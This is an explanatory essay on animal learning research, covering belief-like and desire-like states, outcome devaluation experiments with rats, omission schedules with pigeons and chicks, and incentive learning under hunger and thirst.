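# Belief-like and Desire-like Representations in Learned Goal-Directed Behaviour

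## What does it mean to represent facts and values separately?

A hungry rat in a laboratory chamber presses a lever, gets a food pellet and eats it, and with practice it comes to press steadily. One explanation is that the rat has stored two things: that pressing the lever brings pellets, and that pellets are worth having. The first is a belief-like state, which tracks circumstances or the consequences of actions and helps to guide behaviour accordingly. The second is a desire-like state, which assigns worth to an outcome and so helps to decide which action the animal takes. Psychologists have been testing for about a century whether animals store the two separately, and philosophers have argued for much longer about whether action needs both.

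A rat can represent facts and values separately without thinking in sentences or being conscious of anything. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) say that a pattern of activity in a sensory system can count as a belief-like state if it tracks what is probable, while desire-like states track what is valuable to the agent. Some neuroscientists reject even this undemanding distinction and hold that the brain contains only predictions. On their view, the hungry rat presses because it expects itself to press, and it expects to press because it expects not to stay hungry. Yon and colleagues argue against this view.

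### Belief, desire and direction of fit

People often explain one another's behaviour by citing beliefs and desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that Sally will be at tonight's party. We would predict that Jay will stay away. If Jay had the same belief but longed to see Sally, we would expect Jay to go, so the belief alone is not enough to predict what Jay will do.

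Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. A rat that ignores a lever may not want pellets, or it may not know that the lever delivers them.

Philosophers call the general position the Humean view of motivation, after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, traces to Hume the idea that a belief alone will not move an agent, and contrasts it with Immanuel Kant's view that judging an act to be right can be enough on its own. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, gives the strict form of the Humean position, in which no belief of any kind moves an agent without a separate desire. On this view, knowing about the lever will not make the rat press it unless the rat also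 values the pellets.

Humeans usually distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Beliefs should match the world, whereas desires are satisfied when the world is made to match them. Suppose I believe there is milk in the fridge, and also want there to be, but the fridge is empty. My belief is false, so I should change my mind, whereas my desire is only unsatisfied, which I can fix by buying milk. Yon and colleagues use this contrast to argue that one state cannot easily serve as both belief and desire at once, since a person reaching for a mug has to register that their hand is still at their side while wanting it to be around the mug.

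Philosophers still disagree about what the metaphor of "direction of fit" literally means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains that fit could be a matter of norms (a belief ought to conform to the world) or of causes (the world tends to produce true beliefs, and desires tend to produce a world that satisfies them). The causal reading is more useful for work with rats, because an experimenter can check whether a rat's expectation changes when the lever stops delivering a reward, but it is much harder to say what the expectation ought to do. Some philosophers also think that a single state could have both directions of fit, and they call such states "besires". If besires exist, the strict Humean divide between beliefs and desires is wrong for at least some minds.

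### What a trained animal might have learned

We need to distinguish Pavlovian from instrumental conditioning before we can treat the rat's lever pressing as evidence of anything. In Pavlovian conditioning, an outcome follows a signal whatever the animal does. A dog that hears a bell before each meal comes to salivate at the bell, although salivating does nothing to bring the food. In instrumental conditioning, the outcome depends on what the animal does, as when a rat gets a pellet only if it presses a lever. An animal can respond sensibly to signals without knowing anything about the effects of its actions. A rat might hurry to a lever simply because the sight of it has come to signal food, and an onlooker could easily mistake this for an action aimed at getting food.

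Instrumental conditioning does not guarantee knowledge of consequences either. Edward Thorndike, the American psychologist who gave the first general theory of it, thought his animals had none. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) describes his experiments, in which he shut a cat in a "puzzle box" with food in view outside and a device, such as a lever or a string, that opened the door. The cat clawed, bit and squeezed until it happened to work the device. Over repeated trials the useless movements dropped away and the cat escaped faster, but Thorndike saw nothing to suggest that it understood why its movement opened the door.

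Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, turned this into the Law of Effect. When satisfaction closely follows a response, the response becomes "more firmly connected with the situation", and discomfort weakens the connection. Thorndike believed that this law and a second one, that repetition also strengthens a connection, could account for all learning, including human speech. He explicitly rejected the idea that needing to do something helps an animal to do it. In his account, a difficulty such as confinement is one more stimulus, and relief from it merely strengthens whichever connection brought it about.

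If Thorndike is right, the rat has stored only a link from the chamber and the lever to the movement of pressing. The pellets strengthened this link during training, but the rat need not keep any record of them. The strength of the link reflects both a fact, how reliably pressing produced pellets, and a value, how satisfying the pellets were, and nobody could recover the two quantities from it.

Edward Tolman, another American psychologist, thought this explanation was incomplete. In one experiment from his laboratory that Blaisdell recounts, rats ran a maze nine times for bran mash, which they like. On the tenth run they found sunflower seeds, which they like less. On the eleventh they ran more slowly than before, and even more slowly than rats that had only ever found seeds there. It is hard to see why nine good meals followed by a mediocre one should leave a weaker habit than ten mediocre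 meals. Tolman thought the rats had come to expect mash. But the rats ate the seeds in the maze, so the seeds could have directly weakened their tendency to run, without changing a stored expectation. Later experimenters avoided this problem by using outcome devaluation, in which they make the food less valuable to the animal away from the place where the animal works for it.

That line of work led to the definition of goal-directed action that most researchers now use. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson's version, which the lecture notes *Instrumental Actions* quote, sets three conditions. The animal must represent the causal relation between its action and the outcome. It must also represent the outcome's current incentive value, which is the worth it assigns to the outcome when it acts to obtain it. Finally, the two representations must interact so as to make the action a rational way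 of getting the outcome. The third condition excludes accidents in which, for example, the thought of pellets excites a rat so much that it bumps into the lever. Both representations would have contributed to that press, but it would not be goal-directed.

Dickinson and Pérez (2018), in *Actions and Habits*, turn the definition into two tests. An action meets the desire criterion if changing the value of the outcome changes the action, and it meets the belief criterion if that effect depends on the relation between action and outcome. A habit does not meet both criteria, because a stimulus triggers it as a result of past reinforcement or repetition, whatever the outcome is now worth. Thorndike's theory therefore still explains some behaviour. Dickinson and Pérez think that the goal-directed and habitual systems operate at the same time and that their influences add, so both may contribute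 to a single lever press. This way of classifying rewarded behaviour is still in use, for example in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, a paper from July 2025.

### Three senses of "separate"

The two representations in Dickinson's definition can be separate in at least three senses, so an animal that meets the definition need not have two separate structures in its brain.

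Representations of facts and values may be separate in any of three senses. They may differ in content, with one representing what leads to what and the other representing what is worth having. They may be carried by different cells or different connections. Or they may be independently changeable, so that something can alter one without altering the other.

Information and a directive can differ in content without being represented separately. A red flag on a beach, for example, signals both that the water is dangerous and that swimmers should stay out. The information and the directive have different contents and opposite directions of fit, but the same flag carries both, so a lifeguard cannot withdraw the directive and leave the information in place. An animal could have states of this kind, such as a single internal signal that means something like "food that way, go and get it".

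Two representations also don't need separate vehicles to be changed independently, and having separate vehicles doesn't guarantee that they can be. A tourist map with stars beside the good restaurants shows streets and recommendations on the same sheet of paper, but you can erase a star without changing the streets. In a car stuck in one gear, with the clutch engaged and the wheels gripping, the speedometer and the rev counter are separate instruments measuring different quantities, but neither needle can move without the other.

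In the sense that matters most for behaviour, facts and values are represented separately when each can change without the other. Suppose four lever presses in five deliver a pellet, and a pellet is worth 5 units to a hungry rat. The expected return on a press is 0.8 × 5 = 4. Once the rat has eaten its fill, a pellet is worth only 1 unit. If the rat stores the probability and the pellet's value separately, it can replace the 5 with a 1 and compute the new return, 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, before it touches the lever again. If it stores only the product, 4, it can't update the pellet's value separately, so it will keep pressing at the old rate until enough disappointing pellets have lowered that number. The rat should also be able to revise the probability without changing the value. If the experimenter starts delivering pellets whether or not the rat presses, it should be able to learn that pressing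 is pointless without liking pellets any less.

The different senses of "separately" therefore require different evidence. Brain damage that impairs one kind of knowledge but not the other is evidence about whether facts and values have separate physical vehicles. Devaluing a food and measuring how much a rat presses the lever for it tests whether values can change independently of facts, and the result would be the same whether the rat's brain used two vehicles or one.

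### The thesis in two forms

Even if facts and values are separate in one or more of these senses, we can still ask how value affects action and whether it does so only through learning. This question covers two different claims, which we can call the value claim and the control claim.

The value claim is about need states, bodily conditions such as hunger, thirst or salt depletion. In *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, Dickinson and Balleine (1994) write that these states "do not determine the value of an instrumental goal directly" (quoted in the lecture slides *An Interface Problem*). This differs from the common-sense view that hunger itself makes food more valuable, so the rat works harder for it. They think the animal has to learn what a food is worth when hungry by eating it when hungry, a process they call incentive learning. So if a rat learned to press a lever for an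 unfamiliar food while well fed, and has never eaten that food hungry, it should press no harder when it becomes hungry. Bernard Balleine found this in a 1992 experiment described in *Animal emotion*.

Evidence against the value claim would be an animal that works harder for an outcome the first time it is in a need state, having never consumed that outcome in that state. The experimenter would have to use an extinction test, in which the action no longer delivers anything, so that the animal cannot learn the outcome's new value during the test. The experimenter would also have to consider the effects of signals. Dickinson and Balleine accept that surroundings the animal associates with food can motivate it by a Pavlovian route, so their claim allows for a hungry rat that is simply more active in a chamber where it used to eat. A preference between outcomes would be harder for them to explain.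 For example, a rat that is short of salt for the first time might immediately favour the lever that used to earn salty water over the lever that used to earn sugar water. If nothing about the surroundings explained this choice, the value claim would be hard to defend.

Another objection is philosophical. Matthen argues in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* that hunger simply is a desire to eat, and one that does not derive from any other desire. If so, a need state supplies a desire without learning. Perhaps the two positions are compatible, since a general desire to eat leaves open what these particular pellets are worth. But then the claim that "value reaches action only through learning" would hold only for the worth of specific outcomes.

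The control claim is that learning gives belief-like states, which track circumstances, their control over action. It comes from the American philosopher Fred Dretske, and Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, retells it with another rat, for which pressing a bar brings food only while a light is on. Before training, some state in the rat's perceptual system already registers the light but has no influence on pressing. Training connects the state to pressing because the state indicates that the light is on, which is when pressing brings food. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, uses a computer mouse as a comparison. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, but only because hardware and programming have set things up that way. Similarly, the light triggers the press because training set things up so that it would.

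Evidence for the control claim is not evidence for the value claim, or vice versa, because an animal could fit either one without the other. Nothing in the example of the light and the bar depends on how much the rat currently values the food. One of Thorndike's cats, acting from habit with no current valuation of anything, would satisfy the control claim. An animal that was born knowing what its actions do, but had to taste each food to learn its worth, would fit the value claim and be a counterexample to the control claim.

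Innate behaviour seems the most likely source of counterexamples to the control claim. A moth flies into a flame because an internal state registers light and steers its flight in response, with no learning involved. A defender of the claim can answer that this state is not belief-like in the relevant sense. But if the only reason for saying so is that no learning was involved, the claim becomes true by definition and no experiment could refute it.

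A better test uses animals that have learned something, but not the link in question. Blaisdell describes a 1949 study in which Tolman and Henry Gleitman let rats find equal amounts of food at the two ends of a T-shaped maze, one dark and the other lit. They then gave the rats electric shocks in a separate dark room. Back in the maze, the rats avoided the dark end, although no one had ever punished them for turning that way. Assuming that they chose before the darkness came into view, their knowledge of which arm led to the dark controlled their turn without any training that linked the two. In the shock room, they had learned only that dark places were bad. So if the control claim means that a belief-like state can control an action only through training of that very connection, these rats are evidence against it. A looser version, which requires only that learning come in somewhere, is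 consistent with the result but rules out far less.

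## How does outcome devaluation separate what an animal knows from what it wants?

In outcome devaluation, an experimenter teaches a rat to press a lever for pellets, makes the pellets less attractive somewhere the rat can't press anything, and then returns the rat to the lever. If the rat now presses less, it has probably combined two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets, and that pellets are no longer worth having. Tolman and Gleitman used a similar method when they took rats out of a maze, gave them a reason to dislike darkness, and then watched which way they turned back inside it.

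### Train, devalue, test

In one common version, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenter then takes the lever away. On several days, the rat eats some pellets and soon afterwards gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. Rats readily learn to avoid a food they ate before an illness, so the rat eats fewer pellets each time. Control rats get the same pellets and injections, but at different times, so they go on liking pellets. Both groups then return to the lever for an extinction test, in which pressing delivers no pellets.

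The experimenter devalues the pellets away from the lever so that the devaluation can't directly weaken the rat's habit of pressing. Tolman's rats ate the sunflower seeds in the maze, which could have weakened their habit directly. The same problem would arise in the test if presses still delivered pellets, because the rat could press, taste a pellet that now disgusts it, and become less inclined to press.

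We can work out exactly what a pure stimulus-response learner would do. Suppose that the rat stores only the strength of its tendency to press, and that each press moves this strength a tenth of the way towards the value of whatever follows:

new strength = old strength + 0.1 × (value received − old strength)

Suppose also that training has left the strength at 4, as in the earlier example where four presses in five delivered a pellet worth 5. The illness does not change the strength, because the rule updates it only when the rat presses. In the extinction test each press yields 0, so after ten presses the strength has fallen to 4 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.4. The fall is the same in both groups, including the rats that still like pellets, so the two groups should press equally often throughout the test. A rat that stores the probability and the value separately would differ from the control rats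 before its first press, because if illness has reduced the value of a pellet to 0, the expected return is already 0.8 × 0 = 0.

Some rats behave like the stimulus-response learner. *Stimulus control of habits* describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a different lever for each signal, and some then received lithium chloride after eating the sucrose pellets they had been working for. These rats ate far fewer pellets than rats injected with harmless salt water, but they pressed just as much in the extinction test. They pressed less than the others only when presses delivered pellets again. An experimenter who ran only the rewarded test would have seen that the devalued group clearly pressed less, and wrongly concluded that the rats had been pressing to get the pellets all along.

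Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat as much of it as it likes. This is quicker than pairing the food with illness, and the effect wears off, so the same rat can be tested both with and without devaluation. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, rats had an hour of unlimited access to pellets in a different chamber before each test. On one day they ate the kind of pellet they had earned by pressing, and on the other they ate a familiar kind they had never earned. Each test began with five minutes of extinction, followed by 25 minutes in which pressing earned pellets again. The second kind of pellet controls for fullness, which may reduce pressing for any food. A rat should be about equally full on both days, so if it presses less after eating the earned pellets, the reason must have to do with that particular food.

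### The founding experiments

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats two foods. The rats earned one by pressing a lever and received the other regardless of what they did. The experimenters then paired the earned food with illness for some rats and the free food with illness for others. In the extinction test, rats that had developed an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those that had developed an aversion to the free food.

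Both groups of rats had been sick and had learned to dislike a food, but one group disliked the food it had been pressing for and the other disliked a different food. The first group pressed less. Weakness or a general wariness of eating after illness can't explain this difference, because both groups had been sick. The rats must therefore have kept some record of which food they had been pressing for, contrary to Thorndike's theory, in which they keep no such record.

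It is less clear what kind of record the rats kept. In a later paper, the psychologists Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla describe an older "two-process" theory, on which an animal that gets food in the presence of a stimulus comes to associate the two. The theory holds that this Pavlovian learning gives the stimulus the power to motivate or trigger the response. On this account, the sight of the lever makes the rat think of pellets, and that thought excites it into pressing. When pellets become disgusting, the thought of them no longer excites the rat, so it presses less. The rat has a memory of the food and a current valuation of it, but it need not know that pressing produces the food.

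Colwill and Rescorla's 1985 experiments made this explanation much harder to defend. They taught each rat two actions with different outcomes, then devalued only one of the outcomes. Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013) describe the standard design in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*. A rat learns, for example, to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter devalues one outcome, then offers the rat the lever and the chain together in extinction. Rats tend to avoid the action that used to produce the devalued outcome and keep performing the other.

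A rat that was merely less hungry, less excited or still a little unwell would presumably perform both actions less. The chamber's association with food can't explain the choice either, because the rat received both foods there. A stimulus-response learner would have no reason to favour one action, since both habits would be as strong as they were when training ended. Comparing each rat with itself also makes differences in appetite or energy between rats matter less than they would in a comparison of two groups.

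The lever and the chain are different objects, so the lever may have come to signal pellets and the chain to signal sugar solution. A rat that has gone off pellets might then press the lever less simply because it finds the lever less attractive to approach. Dickinson and three colleagues addressed this possibility in 1996 by giving rats a single pole that they could push left for one food and right for another. When the experimenters devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. Since both actions involve the same object, attraction to the object can't account for the choice. The only plausible explanation seems to be that the rats represented which movement produced which food.

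Rescorla (1996), in *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments*, discusses evidence that testing rats in extinction, when responses produce no outcome, doesn't destroy the knowledge the experimenter wants to measure. Experimenters extinguished a response, or replaced its outcome with a different one, before devaluing the original outcome. Devaluation still selectively reduced the responses that had once produced that outcome. Rescorla noted that devaluing a food takes several days, during which a weakened association might have recovered by itself, but concluded that the associations remain functional. If Rescorla is right, a rat can almost stop pressing while still knowing what pressing used to produce. This would fit the idea that rats store facts separately from whatever determines how much they press.

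### Two criteria for a goal-directed action

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist then at University College London, worked with Dickinson to turn these methods into a general standard for explaining what animals do. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restate their 1990 position. An "intentional" explanation, in the philosophers' sense, appeals to states that are about something, as beliefs and desires are. They hold that an animal's action warrants such an explanation only if experiments show that the action results from the rational interaction of a belief about its outcome and a desire for that outcome.

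These two requirements correspond to the desire and belief criteria that Dickinson and Pérez use. Devaluation tests the desire criterion. To test the belief criterion, the experimenter changes the causal relation between the action and the outcome without changing how attractive the outcome is.

An animal's behaviour can be sensitive to value without meeting the belief criterion. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* reports how often rats put their heads into the food tray, as well as how often they pressed the lever. In the extinction test, rats that had learned to dislike the food visited the tray at 39 per cent of their earlier rate, while the others visited it slightly more than before, at 109 per cent. But visiting the tray produces nothing in extinction, and in training the tray was just where food appeared. A rat might go there because the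 tray signals food, as a dog salivates at a bell, and go less often because the food no longer appeals to it. The drop alone doesn't show that the rat regards putting its head in the tray as a means of getting something.

The two-action version of devaluation goes some way towards meeting both criteria, because the rat has to know which action earns which food in order to give up the right one. But it changes only the food's value (the 5 in the earlier arithmetic), while the facts about how to earn it (the 0.8) stay the same. We also want to know whether the animal can revise the 0.8 when the food's value hasn't changed.

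### Giving the outcome away

The usual method is contingency degradation, in which the experimenter keeps rewarding the action but also gives the same reward when the animal does nothing. Food still sometimes follows the action, but the action no longer affects how much food the animal gets. According to Mannella and colleagues, animals typically then perform the action less.

*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a version with precise probabilities. Rats had learned to press one lever for grain pellets and another for chocolate pellets, with each lever available in its own daily session. The experimenters divided each 20-minute session into one-second periods. The first press in any second had a 1-in-20 chance of producing that lever's usual pellet. The experimenters now also gave one kind of pellet, say chocolate, for free, with a 1-in-20 chance in each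 second the rat did not press.

The chance of a chocolate pellet in any given second is 0.05 whether or not the rat presses the chocolate lever, so pressing makes no difference. Over a 1,200-second session, a rat that presses every second gets 60 chocolate pellets on average, and so does a rat that never presses. Pressing the grain lever is still the only way to get grain, and it raises the chance of a grain pellet in a given second from 0 to 0.05.

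The free chocolate arrives in both sessions, so any general effect of free food should reduce pressing on the grain lever about as much as on the chocolate lever. Free food could keep the rat busy eating or fill it up. Thorndike could add that it strengthens whatever the rat is doing when the food arrives, such as sniffing the tray, and that these habits crowd out pressing. With only one lever, these effects could explain a drop in pressing. If the rat gives up the chocolate lever in particular, it must be keeping track of which pellet each lever produces and whether it would have got that pellet anyway. However, the rat may also get tired of chocolate, which would be a change in value and not in knowledge. Testing both levers on a later day, when the rat has not just eaten a lot of chocolate, should largely remove this problem.

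### Reversing the response

Another way to change the causal relation is to reverse it. In 1932 the psychologist G. C. Grindley rewarded guinea pigs with a bite of carrot for turning their heads to one side when a buzzer sounded. He then required them to turn the other way, and they learned to do so. Carrot followed the buzzer in both stages, so a purely Pavlovian animal, which responds to what the buzzer signals, would have had no reason to change direction.

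A stimulus-response learner would also change direction eventually after a reversal, because the old turn would go unrewarded and weaken while the new one grew stronger. Reversal therefore shows that a response's consequences shape it, but not that the animal represents them. We need devaluation to show that, and the pole experiment is useful because it combines two opposite movements with a change in the value of one outcome.

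An omission schedule is a harsher kind of reversal, in which responding cancels a reward that would otherwise have come. In 1990, Heyes and Dickinson used an example of this, Wayne Hershberger's experiment with chicks and a food bowl. The bowl moved away from chicks that ran towards it and closer to chicks that ran away, but the chicks kept running towards it. They probably do want the food in some sense, but their running doesn't respond to the fact that running keeps the food out of reach. Someone who didn't see how the apparatus worked could miss this, and would naturally say that the chicks wanted the food and thought they could get to it by running.

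### The pigeon that pecks away its dinner

The 1995 paper's record of a single pigeon on an omission schedule shows in more detail how this sort of failure happens. Before omission training, a small visual stimulus had reliably come before food. Pigeons tend to approach and peck at such signals, and this one pecked at a high rate every time the stimulus appeared. The experimenters then withheld food on any trial in which the bird pecked the stimulus.

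At first the pigeon pecked on every trial and so lost its food each time. The stimulus therefore stopped signalling food, and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking it. Once the pigeon held back, the food returned. The stimulus predicted food again and became attractive, so the pigeon went back to pecking, which cancelled the food and restarted the cycle. The pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that animals will often keep this up indefinitely.

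When the pigeon has stopped pecking and food has returned, it has just had several trials in which holding back worked. An animal that wanted food and knew what its pecking did would keep holding back. Instead, the pigeon's success makes it start pecking again. Because this happens repeatedly, its failure differs from that of a slow learner that has yet to discover the right strategy.

The pigeon's pecking rises and falls with how well the stimulus has been predicting food, so something in the bird tracks that relation as it strengthens or weakens. This counts as a belief-like state about circumstances under this report's undemanding definition. But the pigeon lacks knowledge of the consequences of pecking, or at least does not use it to control its pecking.

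Pigeons are disposed to peck at signals for food, and calling this disposition a belief adds nothing. We could describe the pigeon as having one belief that it revises (this light means food) and another that it never revises (to get food, go and peck at whatever signals it). Together with a desire for food, these would produce exactly the observed cycle. But the second "belief" stays the same whatever the consequences of pecking, and if we count it as a belief, we could attribute similar beliefs to the moth that flies into a flame.

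### Allen and Bekoff's objections

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff criticised this approach in 1995, and Heyes and Dickinson's paper is a reply to them. One of Allen and Bekoff's objections is that nobody can test a belief attribution by itself. If a rat keeps pressing the lever after we have made its food disgusting, we can still claim that it acts on beliefs and desires if we change another assumption. We might suppose that it thinks the lever now delivers something else, or that it enjoys pressing. The philosopher W. V. Quine had made the same point about scientific hypotheses in general, which can be tested only together with many background assumptions.

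Heyes and Dickinson accept this and say they never assumed otherwise. They had offered their criteria as useful in practice, without claiming that a single experiment could settle the matter. When an animal's behaviour fails to change, they say, either the behaviour is not intentional or the experimenter has manipulated the wrong thing. In their example, switching rats from hunger to thirst changes how hard they work for sugar water only if they have previously drunk it while thirsty. An experimenter who did not know this would wrongly conclude that the rats were not working to get the sugar water.

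But they also think that too much caution is harmful. We find it so natural to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires that, in their words, "the challenge is to make it go away". People can even explain a sunflower turning towards the sun this way, or a mimosa folding its leaves when touched. Unless we can say what would count against such an explanation, we have no grounds for taking it more seriously in the case of a rat than in the case of a plant. This seems right to me as a reply to the general objection, since Quine's point applies to every hypothesis in science and chemists still reject some of theirs.

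In another essay, *Intentionality*, Allen (1995) suggests why the problem may be less severe than it sounds. He considers the complaint that we infer beliefs from actions and then use those beliefs to explain the same actions. That would be circular if Joe's umbrella were our only evidence that he expects rain, but Joe may also have warned friends about the weather and put his houseplants out in the yard. Devaluation experiments supply similar independent evidence. The rat has already refused to eat the pellets, so the experimenter does not have to infer from its reduced pressing that it has gone off them.

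Allen and Bekoff's other general objection is that the tests take too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Bekoff (1995), in *Cognitive Ethology and the Explanation of Nonhuman Animal Behavior*, argues for cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds through behaviour in near-natural conditions. In nature, food does not retreat from a chick that runs towards it, so it may be unfair to conclude that chicks lack beliefs because they do badly when it does.

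The objection also applies to omission schedules, where Hershberger's chicks still reached the bowl some of the time. Allen and Bekoff suggest that a success rate of around 30 per cent might be enough to sustain a belief that running towards food is the way to get it. People persist with many strategies that work less than a third of the time. A chick with this belief would be mistaken about the best way to get food, but it would still be acting on a belief.

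Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon's pecking recovers after trials in which the bird did not peck and was fed. If occasional success sustained the belief, pecking should instead recover after trials in which pecking had been followed by food. I think this reply succeeds against the suggestion as Allen and Bekoff made it, at least for the pigeon. It is less conclusive about the chicks, because we can't infer from one pigeon's pecking how the chicks' running varied from trial to trial.

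Their broader answer is that natural surroundings are a bad place to look for the difference between the two kinds of behaviour. Evolution has fitted animals to the world they usually live in, so even a fixed reaction will look sensible there. Running towards food generally gets a chick fed, whether or not the chick understands why. To find out whether it understands, we have to put it in a situation, usually a strange one, where the fixed reaction and the informed action would differ. On this view, the question is whether the processes inside the individual animal are rational, and we can't infer that from the fact that evolution has produced useful behaviour.

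Allen would rather begin with many comparisons between species and refine the concepts later, much as chemists studied gold by its colour and density before they knew about atomic structure. One example, which Allen describes as anecdotal, concerns male vervet monkeys. Low-ranking males left with an infant were less aggressive towards it when they could see its mother behind clear glass than when she was behind sheet metal or a one-way mirror. But the mothers could see through the mirror, and when the experimenters later let them out, they were more aggressive towards males they had seen behaving badly. After a few such experiences, males caged next to a one-way mirror spent more time inspecting it than with the infant. Allen thinks this makes it plausible that the males have beliefs about whether anyone is watching.

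The observation is suggestive, and an experimenter who offered monkeys only levers would have missed it. But the males had also had the chance to learn that trouble follows mirrors, and an animal may well inspect a signal of danger without thinking about who is behind it. To choose between these explanations, we would need to change what the mirror signals, or what inspecting it achieves, and see whether the monkeys adjust. So we can use observations of natural behaviour to decide which abilities to test for, but I don't see how they could replace the tests.

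Allen and Bekoff also deny that only rational action can reveal beliefs and desires. A person who believes that an exam is tomorrow may sweat, which is a sign of the belief even though it doesn't help. An animal's reaction might similarly fail both criteria and still result from a belief. Heyes and Dickinson agree that this can happen, but they ask how an observer could tell such a reaction from one not caused by a belief. For example, biologists speak of a bee's "cognitive map", but Heyes and Dickinson see no way to establish that the map is about anything for the bee, rather than just for the biologist, unless it can guide behaviour that makes sense given what the map represents.

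This reply concerns evidence and does not show that the bee lacks such states. We can connect a person's sweating to a belief because we have other ways of finding out what the person believes. Similarly, if an animal passed the tests with one action, we might have some reason to interpret its other reactions in light of what it evidently knows. This would be much harder to justify for an animal that had never passed the tests.

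### What a failed test shows

A failed devaluation test is often hard to interpret because the animal may not have gone off the food, it may dislike the food elsewhere but not in the test chamber, or the experimenter may have recorded too little behaviour to notice a difference. For example, a rat that learned to avoid pellets in its home cage might still eat them next to the lever.

Experimenters can check whether an aversion learned in one place carries over to another. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats pressed a lever for either grain pellets or sugar solution. Contingency degradation, in which the reward is also delivered free, did not change how much they pressed. The experimenters then made the reward disgusting to the rats by pairing it with illness in the home cage. The rats also consumed less of it in the test chamber,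 which showed that the aversion had carried over, but they did not press less. Their pressing therefore failed both criteria for goal-directed behaviour, because it was sensitive neither to whether the reward depended on pressing nor to the reward's current value.

In the amphetamine experiment, rats that had earlier received the drug kept pressing in the extinction test despite the devaluation, but in the same session they visited the food tray much less than rats that still liked the food. The food's new value was evidently already affecting their tray visits but not their pressing. When pressing delivered the food again, they pressed less. Their continued pressing in the extinction test therefore doesn't show that they lacked a current valuation of the food, only that this valuation did not control pressing at that time.

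Rats that keep pressing after the outcome has been devalued may still know what pressing produces. They may not be using that knowledge, for example because long training has turned the action into a habit. Devaluation can reveal action-outcome knowledge only when that knowledge controls the action, so continued pressing doesn't establish that the knowledge is absent.

Passing a devaluation test is more informative than failing one. If a rat stops pushing a pole to the left after the outcome of that push is devalued, but still pushes it to the right, nearly all plausible explanations involve both knowledge of the consequences and a current valuation of them. Whether such states count as beliefs and desires in the philosopher's full sense is a separate question. If the rat carries on as before, there are many possible explanations, and the experimenter has to rule them out one at a time.

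The pigeon's failure is more informative than most because its pecking changed a great deal, in a pattern that a Pavlovian account predicts and that an agent using knowledge of what pecking does would avoid. This conclusion covers only the pigeon's pecking at a signal for food. The same bird might well press a pedal because it knows what the pedal does, but someone would have to run the tests on the pedal to find out.

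## Does hunger change what an animal wants directly, or only through experience?

Heyes and Dickinson warned that an experimenter could easily mistake the behaviour of thirsty rats trained with sugar water for a failed test of desire. The warning came from experiments that Dickinson published with G. R. Dawson in 1988 and 1989. Dickinson and Dawson taught hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned a sucrose solution and the other earned food pellets, and the pairing varied between rats. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and counted lever presses in an extinction test.

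*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) reports that thirsty rats whose lever had earned a sucrose solution pressed more than those whose lever had earned pellets, but only if they had already had the chance to consume both while thirsty. Without that experience, it made no difference which of the two the lever had earned, even though a sucrose solution is mostly water and a thirsty rat that knows what each action earns ought to prefer the sucrose one.

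The inexperienced rats were thirsty and had drunk plenty of sucrose solution during training, but they had never drunk it while thirsty. If the value claim is correct, they should show no preference without this incentive learning.

### More or less of the same need

Balleine's 1992 experiments varied how hungry rats were, rather than switching them from one need to another. According to Lopez and colleagues, half the rats first ate food pellets while they were not hungry. All the rats then learned to press a lever for those pellets while going without food for 22.5 hours a day. Before the extinction test, half of each group ate freely in their home cages and the rest stayed hungry.

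Only one of the four groups pressed less than the others. These rats were full during the test and had previously eaten the pellets while full. Rats that were full but had only ever eaten the pellets while hungry pressed as fast as rats that had gone most of a day without food. Balleine found the same pattern with a solution of maltodextrin, a starchy carbohydrate. Rats trained while well fed also don't press harder when they first become hungry. Together, these findings show that the effect of a change in hunger depends on experience with the food, whether rats go from hungry to full or from full to hungry.

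Habit can't explain why the inexperienced full rats kept pressing, because the experienced rats had the same lever training and did cut back.

Lopez and colleagues repeated the experiment with thirst, using 32 rats. For six days the rats alternated between thirst and free access to water. Half drank a flavoured solution in 30-minute sessions on the thirsty days, and half did so on the other days. All the rats then learned to press for that solution while thirsty. Before the test, half of each group could drink as much water as they liked. The table gives each group's presses in the 30-minute extinction test as a percentage of its presses in the last training session.

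| State in which the rats first drank the solution | State during the test | Presses, compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The last group pressed reliably less than the other three. The difference between the 107 per cent group and the two thirsty groups was not statistically reliable, and with eight rats in a group the figures are noisy, so the 107 per cent is weak evidence that losing their thirst made the inexperienced rats keener.

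The experimenters then let the rats earn the solution by pressing again. The two groups that weren't thirsty pressed at 71 and 77 per cent of their training level, compared with 96 and 85 per cent for the thirsty groups. So the inexperienced rats found the solution less rewarding when they weren't thirsty, but this had not affected their pressing in the extinction test, where they never got to drink it.

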